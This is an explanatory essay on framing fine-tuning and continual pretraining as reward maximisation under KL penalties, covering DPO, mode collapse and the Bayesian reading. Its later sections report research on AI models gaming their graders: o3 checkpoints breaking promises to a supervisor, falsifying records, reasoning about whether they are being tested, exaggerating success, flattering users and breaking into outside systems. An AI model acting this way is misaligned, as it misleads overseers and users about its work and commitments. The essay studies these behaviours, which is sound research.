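Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, start from the same comparison with RL but weight the training examples in nearly the opposite way. If the model solves a question with probability p, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − p. They estimate p from two sampled answers and multiply the SFT loss on the example by 1 − p, so the questions the model fails get the most weight. On a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.4 percent before training, 52.2 after ordinary SFT, 57.4 after the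 weighted SFT and 59.4 after GRPO. Wen and colleagues say their formula is "not an algebraic identity", because they replace the model's own correct answers with the example. Treating SFT as RL can therefore suggest very different changes to SFT, and only experiments can show which ones help.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The other way to describe training as reward maximisation concerns where it ends up instead of its individual steps. For one prompt, RL with a KL penalty maximises

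J(π) = sum over y of π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π‖π_start)

The best policy has an exact formula, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Writing out the KL divergence and combining the two sums gives

J(π) = β × sum over y of π(y) × log[π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

The top of the fraction is nearly a probability distribution, except that it may not add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, fixes that:

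π*(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = sum over y of π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting Z × π*(y) into the previous line gives

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and its value is β × log Z. π* is also the target in *Retaining by Doing*, which compared forgetting under SFT and GRPO.

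Take the earlier example, with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for answers A, B and C, and give the correct answers, B and C, a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, exp(1/0.5) is 7.39:

| Answer | Starting probability | Multiplied by exp(r/β) | Divided by Z = 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.22 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

B is still three times as likely as C because they earn the same reward. With a weaker penalty, A's probability falls further. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of A, B and C approach 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

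*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) compares this formula to updating a belief. The starting model corresponds to the prior belief, and exp(r/β) to the evidence. A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(1/β), which is 7.39 in the example. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the same lead would multiply the odds by about 5 × 10²¹, and a run of 256,000 sampled answers is very unlikely to shift them that much. The formula describes the best policy for the objective, but real training can stop well short of it.

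The formula also shows how to pursue the same goal with the SFT loss. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives a weighted form of SFT. The starting model writes the answers, and each answer is weighted by exp(r/β). In the example, 100 samples would contain about 60 As, 30 Bs and 10 Cs. Weights of 1, 7.39 and 7.39 give totals of 60, 222 and 74, which match the proportions in the last column of the table. As β approaches zero, only the correct answers count, and the method becomes rejection sampling.

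This weighted SFT minimises KL(π*‖π), while RL minimises KL(π‖π*). Both are zero at the same policy, but if the network can't represent π* exactly, the two objectives may lead to different policies. The weighted version also needs the starting model to produce some good answers. In Fan's experiments with Qwen3 models, methods with the same kind of training signal made nearly identical updates when such answers were common, but their updates diverged when such answers were rare.

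### From a model back to a reward

The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × log[π*(y) / π_start(y)] + β × log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it has no effect on which policy is best. For any target distribution q, the reward

r(y) = β × log[q(y) / π_start(y)]

makes q the best policy. Suppose the target for A, B and C is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With β = 0.5, the rewards are −0.90, −0.55 and +1.04. Putting them into the formula for π* returns exactly 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

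This requires the starting model to give some probability to every answer the target can produce, because no finite reward can make an answer with zero starting probability part of the best policy. Language models normally meet this condition in theory, even for answers that RL would never sample in practice. If the target gives an answer zero probability, that answer's reward must be minus infinity.

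Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this inversion to derive DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. To get the DPO loss, they replaced the scores of the better and worse answers in InstructGPT's reward-model loss with β × log[π(y)/π_start(y)] + β × log Z. Z is a sum over every possible answer, which can't be computed in practice, but β × log Z cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. The first term is called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards produce the same preferences of this kind if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and that each family of such rewards contains exactly one that can be written as an implicit reward. DPO therefore doesn't restrict which preferences a model can learn.

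Two methods whose objectives have the same best policy can still produce different models. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, and a separate classifier supplied the true reward. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

SFT can also be derived as a search for a reward. Suppose someone wants to infer a reward from example answers alone. One way is to choose the reward under which the examples score highest compared with the best result any policy could achieve:

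maximise over r: average of r(y*) over the examples − β × log Z

The second term is the value of the best policy. If π is the best policy for r, then r(y*) can be replaced by β × log[π(y*)/π_start(y*)] + β × log Z. The β × log Z terms cancel, leaving

β × average over the examples of [log π(y*) − log π_start(y*)]

The starting model doesn't change, so the only way to increase this quantity is to raise the log-probability of the examples, which is what SFT does. If training raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.432 to 0.8, the implicit reward for "Paris" at β = 0.1 rises from zero to 0.1 × log(0.8/0.432) ≈ 0.06. The combined probability of all other answers falls from 0.568 to 0.2, giving them an implicit reward of about −0.10.

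Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, reach the same result from a more general theory of imitation. They minimise a distance between the model's behaviour and the examples, plus a KL penalty, and obtain SFT when they use the total variation distance. Strictly, their formula for that distance applies only to rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, and an implicit reward can lie outside that range. The shorter derivation above doesn't need that limit.

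Because the term log π_start(y*) is a constant, it adds nothing to the gradient. Wang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty they began with does nothing to hold SFT close to its starting model, and they suggest a lower learning rate to compensate. In one instruction-following comparison, the lower rate raised a model's win rate from 15.6 to 21.5 percent. The theory gives a reason to try smaller steps, but this result doesn't confirm the theory, because smaller steps could help for other reasons. Without assuming any implicit reward, Joshi and colleagues found that gentler settings reduce forgetting.

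### One formula for the gradients

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, combine SFT and RL in one objective:

J(π) = average reward of the model's answers − μ × KL(example answers‖π)

The gradient of the first term is the policy gradient, and the gradient of the second is μ times the SFT gradient. Lv and colleagues then write the gradients of many methods in a common form with four parts:

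gradient = mask × (1/π_ref) × advantage × gradient of π

The mask is 1 or 0 and switches off updates that might make training unstable, as clipping does in PPO. The denominator π_ref determines how much extra weight an improbable token gets. The advantage gives the size and sign of the push, and the gradient of π its direction. DFT and continual pretraining aren't among the methods Lv and colleagues list, but they fit the same form:

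| Method | Mask | Denominator | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining | None | Current probability | 1 |
| SFT | None | Current probability | 1 |
| DFT | None | 1 | 1 |
| REINFORCE | None | Current probability | +1 or −1 |
| PPO | Clipping | Probability when the model wrote the answer | From a value model |
| GRPO | Clipping | Probability when the model wrote the answer | From the group's scores |

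Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT and RL can share one loss without any intrinsic conflict, but two terms in a sum can still change an example's probability in opposite directions. If an example ends in a wrong answer, the SFT term makes it more likely while a reward for correctness makes it less likely. Rewriting the SFT term as an advantage also brings back the division by the model's current probability, so the difference that Wu and colleagues identified remains.

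The unified view led to hybrid post-training (HPT), which chooses between the two losses question by question. The model writes eight answers to a question. If enough of them are correct, it trains on them with RL, and if not, it trains on a written solution with SFT. For the Qwen models one correct answer was enough, so SFT took over only when all eight had failed, which is when GRPO has nothing to learn from. For Llama, at least three had to be correct. These are average scores on six maths tests:

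| Starting model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | HPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.3 | 44.5 | 43.1 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 18.2 |

On the larger Qwen model, HPT's switching between SFT and GRPO worked better than running SFT and then GRPO, which scored 46.5. HPT also had the highest pass@1024 of the methods tested on three competitions. The share of SFT fell during training as the model began to solve more questions. Requiring at least two correct answers before using RL meant more SFT, and it lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 41.9 to 38.7.

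In another test relevant to the disputed factor, Lv and colleagues replaced SFT in HPT with a form of RL on the written solutions. This form sets the denominator to 1, as DFT does, which removes the factor. The smaller Qwen model's score fell from 41.9 to 38.1. HPT uses the written solutions only for questions the model has just failed, where useful tokens may be improbable and the factor should help most. But the replacement also differed from SFT in other ways, so the test can't isolate the factor's effect.

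HPT's results are good evidence for using SFT where RL fails. They are weaker evidence for the unified formula, since a developer could add the same switch while treating SFT and RL as two separate objectives.

### Documents as answers to an empty prompt

These papers derive their results for SFT and RL. Extending them to continual pretraining is an inference from their formulas, not a result they report, but it takes only one step. Since SFT uses the pretraining loss, a document can count as an example answer to an empty prompt, and the reward that reproduces continual pretraining is

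R(y) = 1/π(document) if y is the document, and 0 otherwise

For whole documents, the identity requires extremely large rewards. The 405-million-weight model that Ibrahim and colleagues trained had a loss of 2.17 per token on the Pile before its German training. At that loss, a 1,000-token document has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴². An RL run would practically never sample it, and would have to give it a reward of about 10⁹⁴² if it did. The identity is easier to picture one token at a time, with the text so far as the prompt and the next token as the answer. At the model's typical probability of 11 percent, the reward for the right token is about 9.

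The objective of Lv and colleagues can also include pretraining documents. If these replace the example answers, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, the objective has the same form as the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022.

Continual pretraining also has an implicit reward. For any text, it is β × log[π_after(text)/π_before(text)], or β times the fall in the text's total loss. In the German experiment without replay, the loss on the Pile rose by 1.39 per token, so Pile text has an average implicit reward of −1.39β per token. With 5 percent replay, the figure is −0.40β. On this description, the run without replay maximised a reward that penalised the Pile's mostly English text, although Ibrahim and colleagues never scored that text.

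## What does describing training as reward leave out?

The formulas that rewrite SFT and continual pretraining as reward maximisation are correct, but they can describe any change to a model this way, including a harmful one. They also leave out much of what determines how the trained model behaves, such as the subject of the training text, who wrote it and which model the training started from. Describing training as reward is most informative when someone chooses the scoring rule before training begins, as developers do in RL.

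### A reward for every outcome

In the earlier example, SFT raised the probability of "Paris" from 0.432 to 0.8, which gave "Paris" a positive implicit reward. If a software bug reversed the sign of the update and the probability fell to 0.2 instead, the same formula with β = 0.1 would give "Paris" a reward of −0.08 and all other answers +0.03. The broken model would be the best possible policy for that reward. Adding random noise to the weights would also produce a model that maximises some reward. Any model maximises a reward worked out from the finished model in this way, so describing it as maximising that reward doesn't distinguish successful training from a bug or random noise.

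The reward that reproduces a single SFT step has a different problem, which is that its average stays the same whether the model gets better or worse. The reward is 1/π for the example answer and 0 for everything else, so its average over the model's own answers is always π × 1/π = 1. SFT matches the policy gradient only because the derivation keeps the reward fixed for one step and then replaces it. In the toy model with one weight, the reward for "yes" starts at 2. After one step, the probability of "yes" is 0.62, and the reward has to fall to 1.61. If it stayed at 2, the next average push would be 0.47 instead of SFT's 0.38.

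The reward in reinforcement learning can also change during training. InstructGPT's reward included a KL penalty, which depends on the current model's probabilities. But the rest of its reward came from a fixed reward model that OpenAI had trained beforehand, so OpenAI could check whether the average score from that model was rising. When SFT is described as reward, no part of the reward is fixed in this way.

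A better defence of the reward description is that it has produced useful algorithms. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from it, and a DPO model's implicit reward makes testable predictions, because it also ranks answers that weren't in the training data and people can check that ranking against new human judgements. But describing training as reward can't replace experiments, since it has also led researchers to weight SFT examples in nearly opposite ways.

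Whether SFT counts as a kind of RL is partly a matter of definition. In *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, Christiano uses "reinforcement learning" for any training in which the algorithm receives its objective as numerical feedback, which makes supervised learning a special case. He wanted one name for this category because he considers it important for controlling AI. He also notes that supervised learning is simpler because the information the algorithm receives doesn't depend on its own behaviour, so it doesn't need to explore and can reuse its data. The broad definition leaves out this difference, which matters for what a model forgets and what it can newly learn.

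### Equal rewards, different models

Different policies can earn the same reward during training and still behave differently later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known case from a video game. An agent earned a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both policies earn the same reward in those levels, so the scores can't show which one the agent has learned.

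The same ambiguity arises with language models. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give the example of a reward for helpfulness, which might produce a model that acts like a helpful AI or one that acts like an AI pretending to be helpful, and both could score well. In Anthropic's experiments with reward hacking, giving the model permission to cheat changed how it behaved elsewhere, even though the same cheating earned the same reward.

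Adding a KL penalty seems to solve this, because the objective then has exactly one best policy. But what singles out that policy is the starting model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two answers under the best policy π*:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_start(y₁)/π_start(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero, and the starting model alone sets the ratio, however strong the penalty. If they differ, the ratio also depends on the reward difference and the strength of the penalty, β, so the rewards alone don't determine which answer the best policy favours. In one of the paper's simulations, an answer with a reward of 0.75 had a starting log-probability of −4.05, and a better answer with a reward of 1 had −5.95. The best policy favours the worse answer when β is above 0.25/1.90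 = 0.13, and the better answer when β is below that.

Neither the reward nor the penalty specifies how the model should behave on prompts outside the training data.

### Distribution collapse

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that reward maximisation is the wrong way to think about training a language model. If the objective is only the average score, and one text scores higher than all others, the best policy is to produce that text every time. They call this distribution collapse, and it is the best policy even if the score captures exactly what people want and training explores every possible text.

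In 2021, Khalifa and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". Many different texts would have earned the full reward, and repeating the word earned nothing extra. The model still ended up repeating "Paris" as often as it could, with very little variety in its output.

When many texts tie for the top score, the objective allows variety but doesn't preserve it. Gradient steps then tend to favour whichever good answer is already more likely, as B gained on C in the earlier example with three answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to the objective, whereas other researchers had attributed it to poor exploration or weak penalties. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. A model trained this way produces outcomes in proportion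 to their rewards, so rewards of 3 and 1 lead to probabilities of 75 and 25 percent. The same factor, 1/π, is why SFT reproduces the proportions in its data.

### The Bayesian reading

With a KL penalty, RL moves the model towards the target distribution π*, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a Bayesian update of the starting model. RL with the penalty is therefore a form of variational inference, a standard way to approximate a distribution that is too complicated to calculate exactly.

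On this reading, developers choose a target distribution and then separately choose how to approximate it. Suppose 20 percent of a model's texts contain swear words, and developers want it to stop swearing but otherwise write as before. The target gives texts with swear words a probability of zero and makes every other text 1.25 times as likely. Developers can train the model towards this target, or leave its weights alone and have software discard any text with a swear word and sample again. Separating the two choices helps them tell a badly chosen target from a poor approximation of a good one.

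Korbak and colleagues then argue that the reward isn't what makes RL with a KL penalty work. RL without the penalty leads to collapse, while some methods that minimise a KL divergence, such as ordinary supervised training and generative distributional control (GDC), work well without RL. GDC minimises KL(target‖model) and gets results comparable to RL with a penalty. They conclude that, for RL with a KL penalty, "calling it RL is just a redescription".

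Every target is still the best policy for some reward. Suppose 10 percent of the biographies a model writes are about women, and its developers want 50 percent. A plain reward for writing about women would push the share towards 100 percent. With a KL penalty at β = 0.5, a reward of 0.5 × log 9 = 1.10 gives exactly 50 percent, because it multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by nine. To find this reward, the developers must already know the target and the model's current share. GDC also averages over texts from the target, and supervised training over texts from the dataset, while RL averages over the model's own answers, so their objectives differ from RL's even when the best policy is the same.

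### Replies to the Bayesian reading

A KL penalty doesn't guarantee varied answers. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equally likely answers about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The target distribution has then collapsed, so even a perfect Bayesian update would produce a collapsed distribution. They also show that when a rare correct answer and a common one earn equal rewards, weakening the penalty never makes the rare one more likely relative to the common one.

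Their solution is to raise the reward of every good answer that the starting model is less likely to give than its most likely good answer. In the example with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and β = 0.5, C's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × log(0.3/0.1) = 1.55. The best policy then gives B and C 44 percent each and A 12 percent. In their tests on language models and on models that generate molecules, this change improved both quality and variety.

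Some alignment researchers doubt that collapse is a problem. They argue that a model meant to act should choose the action that looks best instead of choosing randomly. Developers who want ten different solutions can reward the model for solving the problem in a new way after earlier attempts have failed. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical way to keep the model exploring and stop it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up. The Bayesian reading is also less natural for a model that searches the web or talks to people, because the results depend on how the outside world responds.

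Korbak and colleagues point out that a full distribution is useful even when a prompt has one best answer, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because a model's single most probable output is often poor. Staying near the starting model also protects against flawed rewards, which is a strong argument for doing so when people can't judge the answers reliably. The disagreement is partly about whether the model is meant to predict text, and so should keep its uncertainty, or to act as an agent, and so has to choose.

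It is also unclear how well real training matches the theory. Hubinger and colleagues note that developers can limit the KL divergence by stopping early or using PPO, which limits each step, instead of adding a penalty. They suspect that this works much the same in practice, although the mathematical result doesn't cover it. They also note that models' outputs often become less varied during RL, which they take as a sign that training departs from a true Bayesian update. GX-Chen and colleagues' calculation weakens that inference, because an exact update with a small β would also reduce variety. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain some regularities, such as the average reward growing roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The theory also gives little help in choosing training settings.

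### Does a model come to seek its reward?

In a policy-gradient method, the reward sets the size and sign of an update, and so strengthens or weakens the computations that led to the action. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a model trained this way doesn't have to want reward, although people often describe RL-trained models as trying to get it.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of noticing and picking up rubbish. When the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because none of its past decisions were aimed at the button. Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. He notes that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't mainly pursue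 that goal. If the rewarded object is always red, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as it does for high reward.

His claim is narrower than the title suggests. He later added a note saying that the essay covers only policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, such as PPO and REINFORCE. He also wrote that he hadn't analysed what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. He acknowledged that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because they would be useful in all of those tasks.

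Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Turner's essay that for a model that understands its situation well, "choose actions that I expect to lead to reward" will tend to outscore "try to complete the task". The first strategy has this advantage wherever the score differs from real success, so he expects training to favour it. Wei Dai described a curious agent that wonders whether to increase its reward, decides against it, and gradually changes its answer as training reinforces the alternative. Quintin Pope objected that an update can't reinforce an option the agent never tries. The objection is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about tests and grading and may sometimes reason about them unprompted. RL can then reinforce that reasoning whenever it leads to a higher score.

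### Models that reason about their graders

Researchers have since found this kind of reasoning in OpenAI's models. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied part of o3's RL on capabilities, before any safety training. The share of answers on alignment tests in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no alignment tests. Broader reasoning about scoring and oversight also became more common, including in tests of engineering ability. These increases also occurred where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain them.

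Later training reduced the model's reasoning about graders much more on one task than on another. On an impossible coding task, this reasoning appeared in 62.1 percent of answers before alignment training and 58.3 percent in the released model. On a task that tempts the model to falsify records, the reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the model now had better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

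A model's writing about a grader may not determine its behaviour, so Højmark and colleagues tested whether changing a model's beliefs would change how it behaves. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, while in the other copy's documents the preferences are swapped. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader or the users. Describing only the grader's preference would have made the result ambiguous, because the model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing.

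They also applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs for its task. The table shows how often two checkpoints from o3's RL training broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

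In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader also grew during RL, though unevenly. Preferences between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

This is good evidence that RL can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes will be rewarded. But the checkpoints had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one side. The results also don't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues it for some other purpose, so they don't directly refute Turner's claim about what models primarily value. They do count against expecting RL-trained language models to ignore their graders.

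Some apparent reward-seeking may be habit. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A model that keeps exaggerating its success after the user has made clear that this is unwelcome seems to be acting on reflex, since a model trying to please that user would stop. In the comments, nostalgebraist accepts that models also adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but thinks they do so only in some situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the experiment, makes a similar distinction. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests can cheat without considering how anyone will score it.

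### Text that nobody scored

The experiment on promises also shows what a reward description misses about continual pretraining. The models learned from plain-text documents through the next-token loss. In reward terms, this training rewarded each copy for producing memos and articles about graders. But its important effect was on whether the model kept a promise, which the documents had not trained it to do or avoid. The model's behaviour changed because of the information in the documents.

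Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AI systems and their stories about badly behaved ones also get the same positive multiplier, because the loss weights all text equally. Neither set contains a judgement that its characters' behaviour is good. To predict what a model will learn from each set, a developer has to know what the stories are about and how the model connects them with its own role.

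Pruning fits the description even less well. When Xia and colleagues pruned LLaMA2-7B to make Sheared LLaMA, its predictions got worse, which would count as a preference against ordinary text under the formula for the implicit reward. They pruned the model to make it smaller, and the formula would leave this out, because two models that give every text the same probability are the same policy even if one has twice as many weights.

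Even when the training signal really is a score, the word "reward" can hide where the score comes from. Byrnes (2026), in *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, suggests that each source leads to its own kind of failure:

| Source of the signal | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text to imitate | Human vices found in the text | Bing's chatbot urging a journalist to leave his wife in 2023 |
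| Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o's excessive praise of its users |
| Automatic checks | Passing the check by any means | Models breaking into outside systems during tests in 2026 |
| Approval from another model | Tricking the judge | Coding assistants overstating what they have achieved |

These are broad categories based on a few prominent cases, and commercial models go through several kinds of training. Even so, the table is a more useful guide to what might go wrong than saying that all four signals are rewards.

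### Where the reward description helps

The reward description suits questions about a score that exists before training. Developers can use it to ask whether a bad answer could get the highest score, how far the model can move under a KL penalty, or which of two answers the objective favours. It can also help explain habits such as InstructGPT's hedging. Researchers can use it to design new losses if they test the results.

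Viewing training as Bayesian updating can also help developers choose the reward. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely an answer is to have a desired property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and people judge them 30 and 90 percent likely to be accurate. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies 0.8 by 0.3 and 0.2 by 0.9, then rescales the results to 0.57 and 0.43. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities after learning that the answer is accurate. If the developers used 0.3 and 0.9 directly as rewards, the probabilities would be 0.69 and 0.31, which have no such interpretation.
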